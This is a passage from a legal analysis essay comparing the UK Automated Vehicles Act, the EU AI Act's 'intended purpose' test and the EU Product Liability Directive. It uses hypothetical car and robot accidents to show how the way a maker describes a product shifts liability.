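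The Act uses "autonomously" only to describe how a car runs, and settles responsibility separately. Every authorised car must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, a company with general responsibility for ensuring the car keeps passing the test. The company should have a good reputation and sound finances, which ought to rule out a company like the logistics group's $100,000 subsidiary. Its name goes into a public register. If the car can travel with nobody ready to take over, a licensed operator will also have to oversee the journey. The two companies could still blame each other, because the self-driving entity is not penalised for bad driving that was wholly the operator's fault.

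An authorised car commits a "traffic infraction" if it does something that would be an offence with a person at the controls. The government must assume that nobody can prove anything about that imaginary driver's state of mind. A car that runs a red light therefore commits an infraction whatever anyone intended, whereas LASST has to find somebody at OpenAI who acted knowingly. After an infraction, the government can order the company responsible for the car to fix the problem, fine it, make it compensate other road users, or withdraw the authorisation.

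The Act holds a maker to its own description most directly by making it a crime for a company to give the government false or misleading safety information, unless the company took all reasonable precautions. The maximum prison sentence is five years, and senior managers who agreed to the deception are guilty too. The maximum rises to 14 years if the car kills or seriously injures somebody through a danger that accurate information would have revealed.

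The person in the driving seat of an authorised car, the *user-in-charge*, is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself. She still has to be sober and hold a licence. If the car signals her to take over, her immunity ends when the time it gives her runs out. That time must be long enough for her to prepare, and the car has to keep driving safely in the meantime, so a maker can't shift the blame to her by handing back control a second before a crash. Her immunity covers only criminal offences, so injured people need another source of compensation.

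The UK's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* requires an automated car's insurer to pay anyone hurt in an accident the car causes while driving itself, including the person in the driving seat. Nobody has to prove carelessness or a defect. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer. The insurer pays less if the victim was partly at fault, and owes nothing to the person in charge of the car if their negligence in letting it drive itself was the sole cause of the accident.

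### Reserving the words

From 7 January 2027, businesses will commit an offence if they use any of eight terms to promote an unauthorised vehicle to British road users. *New Restrictions on Advertising Self-Driving Vehicles in the UK* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, lists the terms, which include "self-driving", "driverless", "drive itself" and "autonomous". A carmaker may still advertise "autonomous emergency braking", because the phrase describes one feature and not the whole car.

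A second offence applies to makers who avoid the eight terms but imply the same thing. It covers any business communication likely to confuse road users about whether an unauthorised car can drive itself safely and legally. Courts must assume that an unauthorised car can't, so proving that the car drives well doesn't help a maker that never applied for authorisation. A court can impose an unlimited fine or up to two years in prison for either offence, and directors can be guilty through neglect. Morgan Lewis adds that Britain's competition regulator can separately fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for misleading consumers.

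These rules also protect companies that do build self-driving cars. Laura Ayre, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, says such companies need consumers to understand and trust the difference between their cars and ones that merely assist a driver.

### Where the scheme stands

Most of the 2024 Act is not yet in force, including the sections on authorisation and the user-in-charge's immunity. The government can't authorise any car until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles, and the consultation on a draft closed only in September. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation, more than three years after the Act passed.

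The rules on permits for driverless taxi and bus services have moved faster. They took effect on 15 May, and operators could apply to join a pilot scheme a week later, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026). Several companies have been testing cars in London, but the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) noted in October that no fully driverless passenger service had yet started in Europe.

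The insurer's duty to pay first has been law since 2021. For now it applies only to cars the government has listed as able to drive themselves safely, and the list appears to be empty.

### One crash, two cars

Suppose the whole scheme is in force, and a dentist is reading a book while her car steers itself home on a motorway. The car fails to recognise a stationary van and hits it, breaking the van driver's leg and the dentist's wrist. In one version of this case, the government has authorised the car to drive itself on motorways. In the other, the car has the same software, but its maker sells it as driver assistance and never applied for authorisation.

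| | Authorised car | Unauthorised car |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the bad driving? | The authorised self-driving entity | The dentist, whom the police can prosecute |
| What must the van driver prove? | The car caused the crash while driving itself | The dentist was careless, or the car was defective |
| Who pays him first? | The car's insurer | The dentist's motor insurer, if she was careless |
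| What about the dentist's wrist? | The car's insurer pays | She has to sue the maker, and reading will count against her |

The van driver probably gets compensation either way, perhaps from the same insurer, because British drivers must insure against injuring other people and a driver who reads a book on a motorway is plainly careless. The bigger differences are that, in the second version, the dentist faces prosecution and the regulator has no authorised company to discipline.

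If the dentist was instead watching the road and the car swerved into the van too quickly for her to react, the insurer of an authorised car still pays him. If the car was unauthorised, she may not have been careless, and he would have to prove a defect in a claim against the manufacturer, which holds most of the evidence.

The two cars are equally capable, so the result depends on a choice the maker made before the crash. A maker has to apply for authorisation and accept responsibility for the driving if it wants to tell customers they can read while the car drives. If it prefers to leave responsibility with the driver, it must not suggest otherwise. Calling the second car "self-driving" would be an offence, but convicting the maker would not excuse the dentist or compensate the van driver.

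### "Intended purpose" in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes heavier duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, and that classification often depends on a system's *intended purpose*. This is the use intended by the provider (roughly, the developer), as described in its instructions, technical documentation and "promotional or sales materials and statements". The European Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026), although the Commission had proposed postponing the high-risk duties.

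Suppose a Dublin company sells software that reads documents and ranks them. If its website promises to find the best job applicants, the software is high-risk, because the AI Act lists recruitment among the high-risk uses. The company has to manage the risks, make the software keep logs, and design it so people can oversee it. Workday's old claim that its software could reject candidates automatically is only evidence in Mobley's case, whereas under the Act a claim like that would help determine the maker's duties from the start.

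The company could avoid those duties by advertising the same software as a way to "sort any document by relevance" and forbidding customers to use it for hiring. An employer that ranks applicants with it anyway has changed the software's intended purpose, so the Act treats the employer as the provider of a high-risk system. The employer is much less able to carry out a provider's duties than the company that wrote the software.

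EU law on medical devices has allowed something similar. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice considered a product that recorded electrical activity in the human brain. A competitor said the maker, BioSemi, should have had it certified as a medical device. BioSemi replied that it did not intend the product for medical use, and the court held that such a product is a medical device only if its maker intends it for medical use.

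A disclaimer won't always be enough under the AI Act, because sales statements count too. If the Dublin company's salesman demonstrates the software on CVs, a regulator can treat recruitment as an intended purpose despite any disclaimer in the contract. The company could instead admit that the software is for recruitment but argue that it only does preparatory work, which the Act sometimes exempts. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, as software that ranks applicants usually does.

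Classification by purpose works better for software built for one job than for a chatbot with many uses. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, but they don't cover who must compensate people harmed by a model.

### A robot in Lyon

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), deals with compensation. It covers products that companies place on the EU market or put into service after 8 December 2026, while the 1985 rules still cover older products. A company might argue that a chatbot it launched in 2023 is an older product, and a court would have to decide whether the current model is a new product.

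The directive counts software as a product, so a European court should have less trouble than Judge Conway did deciding whether an app qualifies. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any business. A company that puts its own brand on another firm's product also counts as the manufacturer, so it can't avoid liability by saying that the other firm wrote the code.

Suppose a family in Lyon buys a household robot like the Law Commission's, and it injures their baby while cleaning. Under the directive, the maker can be liable even if it took every reasonable precaution. The family has to prove that the robot was defective, that the baby was injured, and that the defect caused the injury.

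A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider how the maker presented the product, including its labels and instructions, so a picture on the box of a baby next to the robot would support the family's claim. A warning to keep the robot away from babies would help the maker but would not settle the case, because the court must also consider reasonably foreseeable use, and families with babies buy household robots.

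The directive makes a product's ability to keep learning relevant to whether it is defective. Manufacturers can usually escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. The maker might therefore say that the robot was safe when it left the factory and learned its dangerous habit in the family's home, but this defence is not available if the defect comes from software the maker still controls, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A maker that can send updates counts as being in control. The directive does not treat a product as defective just because a better version came out later.

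The family doesn't have the robot's logs. If they show that their claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose the relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the maker refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the robot broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury. If the technology is so complex that proof is still excessively difficult, the family only has to show that a defect, or its link with the injury, is likely. The maker can rebut these presumptions.

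The directive gives makers no defence that the product acted autonomously. The nearest is the *development risk defence*, which applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under the maker's control. If the defect is that the robot sometimes fails to recognise babies, tests could have revealed it, even if, as the maker might argue, no test could have predicted the exact movement that hurt the baby. The directive lets EU countries restrict this defence, so the result may vary between them. A maker can also avoid liability if the defect resulted from obeying the law.

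Blaming the user also protects a manufacturer less in the EU than in America. A manufacturer can reduce its liability if the injured person was at fault, but not if somebody else was. In *Benavides*, Tesla owed only its own share of the compensatory damages. Under the directive, a manufacturer found liable to two bystanders would owe them all of their compensatory damages and would have to recover the driver's share from him. It also couldn't rely on its terms of use against an injured person, because the directive overrides contract terms that limit liability. For physical injuries, the directive therefore does much more than AB 316 to make the two descriptions matter less.

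### Losses the directive leaves out

The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property and data, unless people use the property only for work or use the data for work at all. Only human beings can claim for their own losses. Most of the disputes described so far would therefore fall outside it:

- Moffatt lost only money.
- Wolf River Electric is a company, and it complains about damage to its reputation and business.
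- PocketOS and Hugging Face are companies too, and the data they used was for work.
- Mobley complains of discrimination, not a physical or psychological injury.

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents. A firm that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures people, but not if it loses their money. ActuIA's example is JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its agent causes.

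The directive covers deaths like Adam Raine's, but his parents would face another difficulty because its preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice applied a similar distinction to an Austrian newspaper that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A chatbot maker will probably compare its chatbot's answers to that advice. The parents would do better to argue that the defect lay in how the chatbot behaved over months with a suicidal teenager, not in any piece of information it gave him.

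In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law for such cases, the AI Liability Directive, which covered claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's carelessness had caused what its AI did. It could have helped people with claims for financial loss or discrimination, where national law allowed them. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

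Members of the European Parliament are divided over bringing such rules back. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quotes a Green member who said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". This is a good argument for strict liability, but product liability already covers exploding chargers. The case for a new law is stronger for losses that the Product Liability Directive leaves out.

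Even the directive needs national laws to take effect, and these are due by 9 December. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026) reported five days before the deadline that Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament. An injured Austrian generally can't enforce an EU directive directly against a private company.

### What it costs to decide in advance

Authorisation works for cars because regulators know what a car is supposed to do and can compare it with a careful human driver. An AI agent that answers email, buys heaters and writes code has no single human equivalent, and nobody could test it on everything a customer might ask. A regulator could more easily authorise agents for particular jobs, such as prescribing medicine or trading shares. Even for cars, the British government needed years to write the rules, and software changes much faster.

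Strict liability doesn't require a regulator to approve each product, but manufacturers can fairly object that it may make them pay for accidents no reasonable precaution would have prevented. They may then charge more, or keep a useful robot off the market even if it would prevent more injuries than it causes. The directive reduces this problem by making the Lyon robot's maker liable only if the robot was defective. The maker can also insure itself and spread the cost over all its customers, which the injured family can't do.

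Makers may also respond by promising less. In October, Moon (2026) reported in *Tesla's Full Self-Driving is now called Assisted Driving in Europe* that Tesla had renamed the system there while seeking approval in more countries. Germany's transport minister had called the old name "misleading", Salisbury (2026) wrote in *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe*. If drivers have to supervise the car, the new name is more accurate, and a rule that produces such a change is working as intended.

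The Dublin company's quieter advertising is worse, because its software would still rank job applicants and the only change would be that the legal duties move to the employer. Legislators could make this shift harder by classifying a system by its reasonably foreseeable uses as well as its intended ones. The Product Liability Directive takes both into account when a court decides whether a product is defective. A developer would reasonably object that people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything, so nearly every such model would become high-risk. A narrower rule could apply only once the developer knows that many of its customers use the product for hiring.
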